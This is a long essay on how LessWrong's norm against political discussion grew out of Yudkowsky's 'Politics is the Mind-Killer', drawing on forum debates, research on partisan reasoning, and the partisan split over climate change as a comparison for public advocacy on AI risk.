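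Distrust can also widen a disagreement without any error in reasoning. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that gun bans reduce crime and Bob is 20% sure, and both read a report that a ban worked. An honest author would reach the right conclusion nine times out of ten, while a propagandist would report success whatever the truth. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that the author is honest, and Bob thinks 10%. If both follow the rules of probability exactly, Ann's confidence rises to about 95% and Bob's only to about 21%. The gap grows from 60 points to about 74. Bob's trust in the author also falls, from 10% to about 3%, so the next report from the same author will move him even less.

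Theorists have worked out more general versions. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) considers two people who follow the rules of probability and are each 96% sure of a different answer. With a lot of evidence, their views converge on average, but over a short period they can move further apart. One shared piece of news cannpush two such people in opposite directions on a single question. But when their beliefs cover several linked questions, it can do so on all of them at once, according to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025). A widening disagreement therefore does not prove that either side is biased.

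Distrust explains the table experiments less well, because participants only had to say what the numbers showed. Bob can think a report is propaganda and still read it correctly. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) had 1,344 American liberals and conservatives judge 20 politically sensitive statements. Partisans still believed falsehoods that suited their side when they could earn money by being accurate, which suggests that they held these beliefs sincerely and weren't just showing support for their side. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still consider it an open question in the field when a measured bias comes from motivation and when it comes from something else.

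How a forum moderator should handle a quarrel depends partly on why the members disagree. If they are defending their side, more discussion may only give them more practice at it. If they trust different sources, they could make slow progress by asking why. Yudkowsky's comparison with soldiers describes the first kind of quarrel well, but it can also lead people to mistake an opponent with different information for a fanatic.

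### Three conclusions from one premise

Readers could draw three recommendations from the claim that politics damages reasoning: teaching without political examples, keeping partisan arguments off a forum about reasoning, and staying out of political action. These recommendations differ in how much additional support they need.

Teaching without political examples is easy to justify. The gun and skin cream tables come close to a direct test, since the most numerate people found the same problem harder when it was about guns. A teacher who picks the skin cream loses almost nothing. The main doubt is whether students who practise on rashes will use the method on gun laws, as Yudkowsky eventually wanted them to. Better presentation might help with that. When Yu and Opfer showed the data on number lines instead of in a table, accuracy rose by 75 percent, and the improvement was similar for guns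 and skin cream.

Keeping party arguments off a forum also requires judging that the harm from the quarrels would outweigh what members could learn from them. The experiments are little help here, because the participants read their tables alone and nobody could correct them. In the study by Ballarini and Sloman, it made a difference when people had to consider competing interpretations of the data. A political opponent will usually supply such an interpretation, but LessWrong had few conservatives to do so. It also risked losing recruits for AI safety research. Since members could argue about politics elsewhere, the rule had little downside, and it was probably sound for this forum.

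The claim that people reason worse about party questions supports staying out of political action only when combined with a much bigger claim, that action such as lobbying for a law would do more harm than good. For AI risk, that further claim is roughly that political work would draw either the people doing it or the subject itself into party conflict, and that the harm would outweigh anything the work achieved.

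The danger to the people involved is the easier one to limit. An organization can have a few employees deal with legislators while its researchers continue their work, and it can ask outsiders to check its reasoning. The Singularity Institute was too small to do this in 2011, but that is a problem of staff and money. A handicap of about nine points on a question that involves party identity is also a weak reason to give up all influence over laws, especially on a subject where neither party had yet taken a position.

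Whether political work would harm the subject depends on how often a campaign turns a factual question into a symbol of party identity. Kahan and colleagues observe that few facts become such symbols, but most facts have never been the subject of a campaign, so this is weak evidence about those that have. They propose protecting factual questions from becoming symbols of identity, and they reject the idea that this requires taking policy out of citizens' hands. In two studies reported in *The Bias-and-Expertise Model*, political sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own leaning. That is a reason to look for spokespeople in both parties as one way to protect factual questions, and finding them is political work.

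Yudkowsky's rule about policy debates also applies to staying out of politics, which is a choice with many consequences. An honest case for staying out would have to weigh the drawbacks, such as laws that nobody drafted and officials who heard about AI only from the companies building it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson made such a case or recommended staying out in these essays.

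## How the advice became a norm on LessWrong

The first subject Yudkowsky kept off LessWrong was AI. When he set up the forum in 2009, he asked members not to mention the singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a human can) until the end of April. According to a later summary of his announcement, *...And Say No More Of It*, the blog Overcoming Bias had focused too much on the singularity and too little on rationality in the previous couple of months. Members called the two subjects "The Topics that Must Not be Named", and sometimes called the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named", according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*.

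That ban was written down, with a reason and an end date, but nobody wrote a comparable rule for politics. Yudkowsky had already written about politics on Overcoming Bias. LessWrong's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* lists a notice in which he warned readers there that he was about to discuss it directly. In one of the posts that followed, he argued that voters for the two parties usually have more in common with each other than with the politicians they vote for.

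The later version of the forum's introduction, Yudkowsky's *About Less Wrong* (2009), has no rule on politics, but its list of sample posts starts with "Politics is the Mind-Killer". New members who read only that title could easily take it as a slogan against politics and miss the essay's advice about choosing examples.

### Crowley asks how to save the world

On 2 May 2009, just after LessWrong's bar on discussing AI ended, a member named Paul Crowley asked in a post called *The mind-killer* whether the forum could talk about saving the world. He guessed that few readers would put humanity's chance of surviving the next 100 years above 95%, and that plenty would put it below 50%. He argued that reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) had to be the best contribution anyone who cared about future generations could make, and he found it striking that members discussed it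 so little.

Crowley gave three reasons for the silence. Discussion of AI was barred, and many members said openly that they weren't concerned about contributing to humanity. The third reason was that much of what they could do about existential risk would get them into politics, and everyone had already had too many stale political arguments online. He thought very little could be done without changing the decisions of public servants, businesses or large numbers of people. If rationalists couldn't discuss that, he argued, their art would help them get out of bed, solve puzzles about superintelligences and find someone to sleep with, but not much else.

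This challenged Yudkowsky's local strategy, in which a small team does technical work without needing anyone's vote. Crowley didn't mention that strategy, and a member who believed in it could have answered that Crowley's "very little" included the most important thing. He also used "politics" broadly enough to include persuading a company to be careful, though the Singularity Institute's staff were already doing something similar with researchers and donors.

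Crowley hoped that rationalists would argue about politics better than other people because many of them judged actions only by their consequences. They could skip the question of whether the rich deserve their wealth and ask which policy does the most good. An extra pound does less good for a rich person than for a poor one, so inequality lowers total well-being, and a defender of markets has to show that the extra output more than makes up for the loss. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, two people who own 10 and 90 are worse off in total than two who own 50 each, unless inequality makes the unequal pair's combined wealth two-thirds larger.

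The arithmetic is quick, but it doesn't show how much inequality adds to output, which economists on the left and right disagree about. The gun-ban tables suggest that people misread evidence on this kind of factual question. Agreeing on a moral theory would have settled some disputes about what people deserve, but most other disputes would have remained.

### The replies to Crowley

The cryptographer Hal Finney replied that most interest in politics is like interest in sport or films, which are fun and give people something to talk about. Almost nobody can change policy, he argued, so learning the truth about a political question has practically no value for the average person. Finney suspected that people who felt otherwise were flattering themselves, and called politics a "mind-seducer". He also doubted that everyone who worried about existential risk should work on it, because someone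 who writes billing software for health insurers helps create the wealth that pays for specialists.

Finney's argument is strong for disputes that millions of people have already joined, but much weaker for existential risk. Another member estimated that perhaps a few hundred people in the world were seriously working on existential risk, and concluded that one more could make a large difference. That member was thinking of donations and better academic discussion, but the same reasoning applies to briefing an official on a subject nobody else has raised.

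A second group of replies concerned whether political action works even for people with influence. One member listed policies that he thought had not prevented what they were meant to, among them alcohol prohibition, the criminalization of prostitution and banking rules against excessive risk. The answer was that such failures come from a political system that rewards the appearance of action, and that small groups of good thinkers had sometimes improved the world without taking part in elections. The examples were Francis Bacon's promotion of the scientific method, Louis Pasteur's germ theory and the doctors who learned to wash their hands. These are cases of private persuasion, or of inventions that spread because they worked. They are encouraging for a research institute, but we can learn little from them about a danger that companies have a financial motive to ignore.

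Other members agreed that politics mattered but wanted to do something else first. One argued that even if everyone on the forum agreed on a policy, nothing would happen, since much larger groups had campaigned against marijuana laws with little success. He preferred to "raise the sanity waterline" by spreading short, attractive summaries of what the forum had learned about reasoning until the general public thought more clearly. Another suggested getting rich, because money would make their altruism more effective.

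One member also drew on Hanson's picture of politics as a tug-of-war. He saw no point in discussing the Iraq war, but thought rationalists could achieve the most on important issues that few people were pulling on, such as existential risk. Since the forum already knew of such issues, he asked what it would gain by finding more. His reasoning favours political work on existential risk, but he used it to argue against looking for more political topics.

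Few of these replies depend on the claim that politics damages reasoning. One member feared that political threads would drown out everything else and attract people unprepared to discuss them rationally, so he wanted members to take their skills to other forums. The rest mostly thought politics was a poor use of time. That view gives people a reason to avoid legislators as well as party arguments, so it is a more likely source of inaction than the 2007 essay.

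### Votes instead of a written rule

Members enforced the custom mainly by voting. Under the rules in *About Less Wrong*, each vote moved a comment's score by one point, and the site collapsed a comment for most readers when its score fell to −3. Only the net score counted, so a comment with 20 upvotes and 23 downvotes was collapsed just like one with three downvotes and no upvotes. In the main area, members needed 20 points to post, and each vote on a post changed its author's total by ten. An author therefore lost 20 points if a post received two more downvotes than upvotes. Editors also chose which posts went on the front page and could remove off-topic posts.

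This voting system let a determined minority enforce an unwritten norm, as long as the other members didn't bother to vote. It also made the norm hard for outsiders to see, because they couldn't tell from a low score whether readers objected to the subject, the argument or the tone.

Around 2012, a member asked why comments about global warming got so many downvotes, even when they only explained mainstream science. Another described a "tacit moratorium on partisan-coded issues" that didn't directly concern rationality or, to a lesser extent, AI. He said it covered even questions on which members broadly agreed, because a site that loudly took one side would attract more people from that side and lose its focus. Religion was an exception, partly because the forum had criticized it from the beginning. He added, with some embarrassment, that the forum had an unusually large share of libertarians,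 who were still arguing about climate policy among themselves. A third member doubted there was a pattern, since other comments on warming in the same discussion had neutral or positive scores.

The member who had complained then asked whether AI could remain an exception if its risks became as controversial as climate change. He argued that if the forum couldn't discuss global warming now, it wouldn't be able to discuss AI once Google or some other company saw the discussion as a public relations problem. He was told that AI would probably remain an exception, as religion had, because too many central members cared about it. AI did keep its exemption on LessWrong, but that could only protect discussion among people who already took AI risk seriously.

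### A dispute over the slogan, and an experiment

On 26 January 2012, a member called thomblake objected in *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer* that the advice had grown beyond its original scope. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had asked people to avoid political examples when discussing other subjects. He argued that someone who wanted to discuss politics itself, and had something to say about rationality, should be able to post without losing points for the topic alone. He conceded that the problem might be limited to a few people, including himself, who had taken the message too far. He suggested a separate thread for political discussion.

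The first replies defended the taboo. One member called it one of the best things about the forum, and said that anyone who thought they could make a political point without it degenerating into a sprawling, useless argument was probably wrong. Another predicted that a separate thread wouldn't contain the damage, because readers would learn who was a Blue and who was a Green and then vote accordingly on every other subject. One member was grateful not to know the politics of most of the members they recognized, though another could already label many of them from their comments. Somebody proposed that members use secret second identities for political discussion.

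The member who feared the labels described the norm as a scale of rising penalties, with well-regarded members able to get away with more. Although he firmly defended the taboo, he wrote that members could discuss politics if it ever really mattered to the forum, and his first example was a bill before the US Congress to regulate research on friendly AI. No such bill existed in 2012, and a community with no practice in discussing legislation was unlikely to write one.

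Critics complained that the taboo covered too much. One did not want to debate whether President Obama's State of the Union address was good policy or good politics, but found that a vocal group also objected to discussing feminism, the purpose of juries, and democracy versus authoritarianism. These topics went far beyond the contemporary party quarrels Yudkowsky had warned about.

The discussion also produced a version of the argument that did apply to political action. A member noted that people who want to change a law have good reason to tolerate bad arguments from their allies. In the member's example, a crowd wonders whether some birds are an oment against throwing heretics to the lions, and someone who wants to stop the killing should agree that they are. Another member accepted this but worried that people who keep defending their allies' false claims may end up believing them, which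 would make coalitions dangerous for anyone who needs accurate beliefs. The danger seems real, but an organization can limit it by choosing allies carefully and letting its researchers say when an ally is wrong. The exchange was also about whether to allow a thread on a website, and nobody had proposed a coalition.

The forum did try separate threads for politics. After a poll and a test, a member opened the *Politics Discussion Thread August 2012* (2012) with four rules. The first was that each new comment should introduce an argument and replies should address it. The second was that members should vote on whether an argument was convincing in its context, so that they would vote up two good arguments on opposite sides. The other two were that each comment should ideally contain one argument, and that people should discuss issues rather than parties where possible. The organizer thought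 only the first rule was strictly necessary. He also told anyone who hadn't read Yudkowsky's essay to do so. Members argued about public healthcare, income redistribution, and whether opponents of abortion should support free birth control pills.

Some members downvoted the *Politics Discussion Thread January 2013* (2013) itself. When someone asked why, since the regular thread was supposed to be an accepted exception to the norm against politics, he was told that some people didn't want a regular exception. Another member downvoted the thread to discourage what he saw as a recent push for more politics. A defender replied that the discussion had so far been polite, informative and honest, and that many people had become irrational about whether politics makes people irrational.

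The comments support both sides to some extent. Members disagreed about immigration, alcohol and gender without the collapse that the taboo's defenders had predicted. But several linked to essays on "human biodiversity", a name for claims about innate differences between races, and anyone who feared attracting political enthusiasts could point to that. The threads were also too few, and their participants too self-selected, to show what would have happened if LessWrong had relaxed the taboo generally.

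One member in the January thread noticed that people constantly discussed which political beliefs to hold but hardly ever which actions to take. He had lost interest in politics mainly because he didn't know what actions were open to him, and he asked how to find out. Someone replied with the example of a man in eastern Europe who was demonstrating against his government, and suggested that he could achieve more by explaining the government's faults in an English newspaper than by being the 10,001st protester. Crowley had asked for this kind of sensible advice in 2009, but it was rare. The forum had made an exception for political opinions, but lobbying and organizing still received little attention.

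### Readers who cry politics

In October 2013, Chris Hallquist, another member, argued that readers were using advice meant for writers as an excuse to object to remarks as too political. He imagined Greens who oppose a trip to the moon, some because they believe the moon is made of cheese. A sensible Green who hears a suspected Blue mock this belief will feel an urge to object that the remark is too political. Hallquist thought the Green should resist the urge, because the remark is true and isn't about whether to go to the moon.

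Hallquist's real example was a post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, who had argued that rejecting human-caused global warming was a better sign of irrationality than believing in God. Members downvoted the post to a score below zero. Yet respondents to the forum's 2012 survey put the probability of human-caused warming at 79% on average, with a median of 90%. In the most popular reply, which had a score of 44, a commenter complained that Armstrong had mixed up separate questions about the climate, from the amount of warming to the right policy. Hallquist found no such confusion in the post. He suspected that libertarian readers who accepted the science disliked hearing their political allies called irrational, and had looked for a respectable objection.

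Others defended the downvotes. One thought members had objected to making a belief associated with one political party part of the forum's identity. He also thought a single belief was a poor test of rationality, which depends on how people respond to new evidence. Both explanations fit a low score, and one post isn't enough to tell which is right. Hallquist's conclusion holds in either case. Wider society decides which factual questions become Blue or Green, so a forum that avoids such questions lets outsiders choose what it can discuss.

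In *Politics is hard mode* (2014), Rob Bensinger wanted to replace the slogan with "hard mode", a video-game term for a difficult setting, which describes politics as hard without insulting the people who take part. He began with objections from Miri Mogilevsky, who liked Yudkowsky's essay but had first seen its title used as a sneer in comment threads. She asked whether a woman who describes her experience of mostly male gatherings is talking about politics. If so, the taboo would keep the organizers from learning why so few women came. Bensinger added that people tend to see existing arrangements as neutral and objections to them as political, so a ban on politics can favour whatever a group already does.

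Yudkowsky replied that he should often have written "national politics as seen on TV" where he had written "politics". He exempted local community matters and said he was suspicious of people who considered conventional national politics the most important thing to discuss. This position is close to Hanson's advice about the rope and leaves room for work on a neglected law. But his reply came more than seven years after the essay, in a discussion that far fewer people were likely to read.

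Scott Alexander, the author of the blog *Slate Star Codex*, defended the old phrase. He thought "hard mode" sounded like a dare. He argued that a player who loses a hard game knows it and can choose an easier setting, but someone whose judgment has been ruined by politics may spend a lifetime believing that everyone else is wrong. He also reported that typical posts about race and gender on his blog had about 8,000 page views in 2014. The rants he labelled "things i will regret writing" had about 16,000, roughly five times as many as posts on rationality or on transhumanism, the use of technology to enhance humans. He concluded that LessWrong was "massively at risk of falling in love with politics".

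His figures are good evidence that some political subjects would have crowded out the forum's main work. They are weaker evidence against politics in general, because his ordinary political posts were in a group that got around 3,000 views, only somewhat more than posts on rationality. A post on liability rules for AI developers would probably have drawn a similar number.

Bensinger was more worried that a forum known for despising politics would drive away people with the contacts and skills to handle public controversies. Alexander answered that such skills are more common among business managers, team captains and people with nonprofit experience than among people who argue about abortion. He was probably right about the people who argue about abortion, but neither of them discussed the people the community would later need, who had worked in a legislature or run a campaign.

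### What the surveys can show

The forum's surveys offer some evidence on whether the norm kept members with different views together. Only about 30 of the 1,090 respondents to the 2011 census called themselves conservative. The numbers of liberals and libertarians were too close to tell which group was larger among readers, even if the respondents had been a random sample.

The respondents were volunteers, about one for every 100 monthly visitors. Regular members were probably more likely to answer than casual readers, and anyone who had left in annoyance could not be counted. But the shortage of conservatives is too large to explain this way. Even if conservatives had been half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would have been only about 5%. The taboo may have helped liberals, libertarians and socialists share a forum, but it did not attract many American conservatives,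 whom Yudkowsky had been anxious not to offend.

Many respondents also knew the norm better than the writing it came from. Bensinger mentioned in the discussion of his post that 22% of respondents to the latest survey at the time had read at most about a quarter of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected essays. Later surveys are a less reliable guide to the whole readership because turnout fell from over 3,000 in 2016 to 558 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *LessWrong*.

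### From the front page to personal blogs

The custom moved some political arguments to other websites, where LessWrong's readers could still read them. Around 2013, Alexander started his own blog and Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction, according to the entry on LessWrong at the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. One contributor who preferred to write elsewhere listed the requirements that made posting on LessWrong a chore, and put "no politics" first.

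When a new version of LessWrong replaced the old one in March 2018, moderators could keep a post off the front page but leave it on the author's personal blog, a milder step than removing it. They tended to do this with highly divisive topics, and a note on the site told authors to avoid political topics if they wanted their posts on the front page. Moderators later disagreed about the reason for this. Two of them preferred to ask whether a post would still matter in ten years, which would allow a post on a lasting question about government but not one on the week's scandal. A third found that newcomers who saw political posts on the front page made the discussion worse, and wanted to keep the explicit rule. In January 2020 the moderators issued a separate notice about discussing elections.

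In 2026, LessWrong lets members write about politics but restricts how prominently the site displays those posts. LessWrong's *Politics* page, as of April 2026, lists posts that members have tagged as political, starting with *Politics is the Mind-Killer*.

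## The comparison with climate change and other fears of public attention

LessWrong's moderators could decide how prominently to display political posts, but the community could not control how the public would argue about AI risk once it reached the news. Climate change was the obvious warning. Scientists had found a danger, public figures had campaigned about it, and within about ten years a person's party had become a good predictor of whether they believed climate change was happening. Whether AI risk was likely to become partisan in the same way depends on why Americans divided over climate change.

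### How opinion on warming divided

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the hot summer of 1988, and at first their party made hardly any difference to their views. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010, and found that in 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents worried about warming to virtually the same degree. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, and later Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, followed another Gallup question, about when the effects of warming would begin. These are the shares of each party who answered that they had already begun:

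| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| 2006 | 45% | 70% | 25 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |

Between 2001 and 2008 most of the change came from Democrats, whose share rose by about 15 points while the Republican share fell by 7. In the next two years the Republican share fell by another 13 points and the Democratic share by about 6, so something that affected both parties, such as the recession, probably explains part of the Republican drop. Among all Americans the share was higher in 2016 (59%) than in 1997 (48%). The public had therefore come to take warming more seriously despite the division, but passing a climate law now depended on which party controlled Congress.

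The partisan gap was already 25 points in March 2006, before Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* reached cinemas later that year, and it was slightly smaller a year later. The film therefore cannot have started the split, though it may have contributed to the Republican drop after 2007. Guber suggests that activists like Gore, a former Democratic vice president, emboldened their opponents as well as drawing attention to the danger.

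Party also came to predict how much people worried about air pollution, toxic waste and the loss of tropical rainforests. Guber combined people's answers on six environmental problems into a score from 0 to 18. A liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher than an otherwise similar conservative Republican in 1990, about 2 points higher in 2000 and about 4.5 points higher in 2010. Rainforests and toxic waste got much less publicity than warming in those years, so some of the division probably came from the two parties drifting apart in general. An issue can become partisan without a prominent campaign of its own, so keeping AI risk quiet would have protected it only partly. Still, warming had the widest party gap of all the national problems Gallup asked about in 2010, wider than illegal immigration or health care, so the general drift can't explain all of the division.

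### Party leaders, industry, remedies and loyalty

The best-supported explanation is that voters took their views from politicians. Most people never read climate science, so they rely on leaders they trust, and may assume that whatever the other party's leaders say is wrong. *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research and describes how Republican politicians began to deny or question the science after the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, while leading Democrats made climate change central to their programme. Republican voters who had heard little about the subject then turned to their own leaders for information.

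Some of the evidence for this is causal. Meyer (2018) compared states where a Republican narrowly won the election for governor with states where one narrowly lost. Since these states should otherwise be similar, a later difference in opinion probably comes from the election result. A Republican win made Republican residents 11 to 16 percentage points less likely to believe in global warming and had no such effect on Democrats.

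Leaders can also drive away the other party's voters. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) compared changes in climate scepticism across nearly 200 polls with the content of news coverage. They concluded that messages from Democratic leaders had caused a backlash among Republicans, and supported this with an experiment on 3,000 Americans. According to Stecuła and colleagues, the news carried many Democratic statements on the climate in the years after Gore's film, but Republican statements were fewer and more ambiguous until the Tea Party, a populist movement inside the party, emerged in 2009. A campaign whose best-known speakers all belong to one party can therefore lose the other party's voters before that party's leaders have said much.

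*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their views of evolution. This difference suggests that distrust of scientists alone does not explain their climate scepticism.

McCright and Dunlap found a similar pattern when they compared people by how well they said they understood global warming. Among Democrats, 79% of those who claimed to understand it very well thought its effects had begun, compared with 62% of other Democrats. Among Republicans, the figures were 37% and 44%. This would make sense if people who follow politics know better what their side thinks. But people with strong opinions may also overrate their understanding, and Guber mentions an earlier study of the 1997 debate that found the parties divided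 most among people who knew little.

Jaffe (2018), who had worked with environmental nonprofits, points out that leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed in 2008 about what the research implied, although their voters were already 34 points apart. Republican voters must have been listening to somebody else, perhaps the Bush administration, which had challenged the science, or the radio host Rush Limbaugh. Voters also influence politicians. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's primary in 2010, and other Republicans could see that they might lose theirs if they made a similar proposal.

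A second explanation is that companies and their allies funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science. From the early 1990s, conservative think tanks, with support from oil and coal companies, promoted a small number of scientists who disputed the evidence. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis of 91 organizations opposed to climate action, which found that they received a total of just over $900 million a year in the early 2000s, though many also worked on other subjects. Journalists helped by giving both sides equal space for the sake of balance. Opinion tends to be most divided in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, which also suggests that economic interests matter. But the paid doubters did not appear much in American climate coverage when it peaked after 2006. The money may have influenced Republican politicians more than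 it directly influenced voters.

People may also deny a problem because they dislike the solution. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this by giving people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with different remedies. Duke Today (2014) reports that 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated when the remedy was a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats. *Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) found in four later experiments that disliked and welcome solutions also made liberals and conservatives differ more on how much an issue mattered to them.

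Dislike of regulation helps explain why Republicans rather than Democrats became sceptical about climate change, but it does not explain the timing, since conservatives already distrusted regulation in 1990. It also does not explain why Republicans like carbon pricing less than Democrats do, even though carbon pricing relies on markets. For AI, a law restricting what companies may build resembles the remedy that only 22% could accept, but funding for safety research does not.

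Group loyalty can sustain a division long after its original causes have faded. Kahan and colleagues argued that holding the group's view protects a person's standing with friends and coworkers. Dunlap and colleagues add that Americans increasingly treat their party as part of their identity and distrust the other side. A meta-analysis cited in Rode and Ditto's *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged* (2021) found that party and ideology were two of the strongest predictors of downplaying climate change, though this finding doesn't explain how the link arose.

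People can also disagree more about laws than about facts. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found in national surveys from 2014 and 2016 that most Republicans believed in climate change, though less strongly than Democrats. Members of both parties supported climate policies from their own party. Persuading everyone that a danger exists may therefore not be enough to pass a law.

Business interests and a dislike of regulation gave Republican politicians reasons to oppose climate laws. The disagreement then spread to voters, and party loyalty sustained it. By 2014, AI risk had barely entered this process. No party had a position on it for voters to copy, and no serious bill threatened an AI company's profits. Advocates had time to find supporters in both parties before anyone else defined the issue, but a careless campaign could have made it partisan sooner.

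### Phone chargers and Skynet

Members of the early AI risk community could have feared at least four things from public attention. Americans might divide over AI risk by party or into other hostile tribes, people might ridicule the warnings, AI researchers might feel attacked, or a government or company might respond by trying to build powerful AI first. Each fear calls for different precautions. Better speakers reduce ridicule and a friendly tone helps with researchers, but a persuasive speaker could make a race to build AI more likely.

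Roko's *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* (May 2009) asked LessWrong how to change the minds of millions of people about friendly AI. Roko was responding to Michael Anissimov's website "Terminator Salvation: Preventing Skynet", which used the release of a new *Terminator* film to publicize essays on AI safety. In the films, Skynet is an AI that tries to exterminate humanity. Roko thought the association with fiction was probably unhelpful but the publicity was probably worth it.

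Roko wanted to know how public opinion on the environment had shifted and whether advocates of friendly AI could copy the process. Many people he knew had started recycling food containers and unplugging their phone chargers, and he thought they did so because it had become socially acceptable, not because they had worked out the effect on emissions. In March of that year, Gallup had found Democrats and Republicans 36 percentage points apart on whether global warming had begun. Nobody in the discussion mentioned this division, perhaps partly because Roko's examples came from Britain, where climate change divided left and right less sharply.

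The first objection in the replies to *Changing accepted public opinion and Skynet* was that public concern might be useless. A member asked why mass concern about AI should do any better than environmentalism, if environmentalism had mostly led people to unplug their chargers. It also wasn't obvious what an ordinary person could do apart from donating to the Singularity Institute. Roko answered that public opinion had also led to new work on clean energy and to the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change. He expected public opinion to lead to research and policy planning, which would then produce solutions. Another reply argued that ordinary voters have to understand the problem because they elect the politicians who control research money.

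Other members worried about ridicule. One thought extra publicity could help, but feared that linking the cause to "nut jobs" would put off the rational people the community needed. Another complained that once a fictional danger becomes famous, anyone who discusses the real one looks like a fan who can't tell the difference. Someone predicted that a general fear of AI would spread to harmless products, so that people might avoid the search tool Wolfram Alpha because it seemed too much like AI.

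One member, who was a donor to the Singularity Institute, thought the problem was the argument itself. Everybody already knew from films that AI might kill people, just as a meteor might. In this member's view, the institute's supporters had not shown how they got from "possible" to "likely", and observers who noticed the gap took them for a sort of religious cult. Answering this criticism requires better public arguments rather than silence.

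The discussion touched on politics only once or twice. A member called the passage about environmentalism a "mindkill magnet" that Roko should have left out, and Roko toned it down. The complaint was about quarrels on LessWrong, where many readers were environmentalists and might take offence, not about Democrats and Republicans dividing over AI.

### Losing credibility

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post by a graduate student in pure mathematics, makes the case about reputation more forcefully. It starts from the idea that people keep a rough mental score for everything they hear about. When listeners find a claim absurd, they lower their score for both the speaker and the speaker's cause. An advocate with little credibility can therefore make people less willing to think about existential risk, even if everything the advocate says is true.

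The post's main example was Yudkowsky. The student had met many clever people who ought to have taken existential risk seriously but who had heard of him and did not find him credible. One statement seemed especially harmful. In it, Yudkowsky named a colleague who would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" if a meteorite killed him, and another who would watch for a second Yudkowsky able to take over the project. He said he then knew of nobody else who could do that. Listeners could easily take this as a claim that he was more valuable than nearly everyone alive, which they had no way to check.

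The student concluded that donating to the Singularity Institute probably increased existential risk, and suggested that donors withhold money until its staff became more careful. This was a serious threat to an organization that relied on a few donors. Carl Shulman disagreed and thought the institute helped the cause overall. Michael Vassar, one of its leaders, apparently felt that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be of much help, though the student acknowledged possibly misunderstanding him.

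A relative newcomer replied that the post, if anything, understated the problem. This reader took technological risks much more seriously because of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson, but kept noticing things on the site that outsiders would see as signs of a cult. Two members then went through published checklists for identifying cults and disagreed about how many items applied to LessWrong.

The evidence was mostly personal experience, and the student's acquaintances were probably not typical of the audience the institute hoped to reach. In February 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the institute and that its criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. The student wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they had seemed.

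This fear is a reason to choose speakers carefully, and some readers even wanted more publicity. One member took the discussions about public relations as a sign that the community should advertise, and proposed a computer game in which players try to upload their minds before an unfriendly AI turns the universe into paper clips. There is nothing in the post about political parties. Its remedy was for the institute's staff to avoid claims that sounded self-important.

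### AI researchers and an arms race

AI researchers had their own reasons to dislike talk of catastrophe. Bold predictions had hurt their field before. In 1973 the Lighthill report criticized AI's lack of progress, and British funders sharply cut their support. Another period of disappointment followed in the late 1980s. Researchers who had lived through these "AI winters" could easily see talk of superintelligence as hype that could lead to another.

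In 2009, however, LessWrong's members worried more about these researchers' indifference than their hostility. One commenter on Roko's post argued that the people who needed convincing were AI researchers, a few thousand at most, and assumed that all of them had heard of the issue. Another replied that almost nobody in their own AI department had. A third looked through a recent issue of a leading journal and found papers on handwriting analysis and face recognition, but nothing that looked like the start of an intelligence explosion. A different member advised advocates to "name names" if anyone was working on a dangerous project, which would have antagonized the people named.

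The fear of a race comes from first-mover reasoning, which can lead an official to want powerful AI before a rival country has it. If it does, publicity about AI risk is dangerous even when it persuades people, especially if those people control armies.

Neither Roko's discussion nor the 2010 post expresses this fear, although one commenter came close to an example. During a discussion of whether a display of frightening military robots would make the public take AI seriously, the commenter mentioned Shakey, a robot that the Pentagon's research agency funded in the 1960s. According to the commenter's father, grant proposals for such work usually implied that robot soldiers were coming soon. If the story is accurate, exaggerating what AI could do in war once brought the field more money. The commenter told it as a joke about slow progress and drew no conclusion about publicity.

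### A tribal belief on the forum

The clearest early worry about tribalism concerned LessWrong. In April 2012 a member noticed that some of the rudest recent conversations there were about whether AI risk was serious and what to do about it. The latest example was the comment thread on a discussion between Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, and the AI researcher Pei Wang. To the member, rudeness also seemed more common where the forum's opinion differed from the mainstream. The member asked whether estimates of AI risk were becoming a "tribalized belief category" and the subject had turned into a mind-killer.

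The two tribes in this case were the forum and the outside experts who disagreed with it. This worry was quite different from a fear of Democrats and Republicans, and in one way more uncomfortable, because it suggested that the community's own members were treating arguments as soldiers. AI researchers who were treated rudely there would also have had less reason to listen, so tribal behaviour on the forum could have made them hostile, which advocates needed to avoid.

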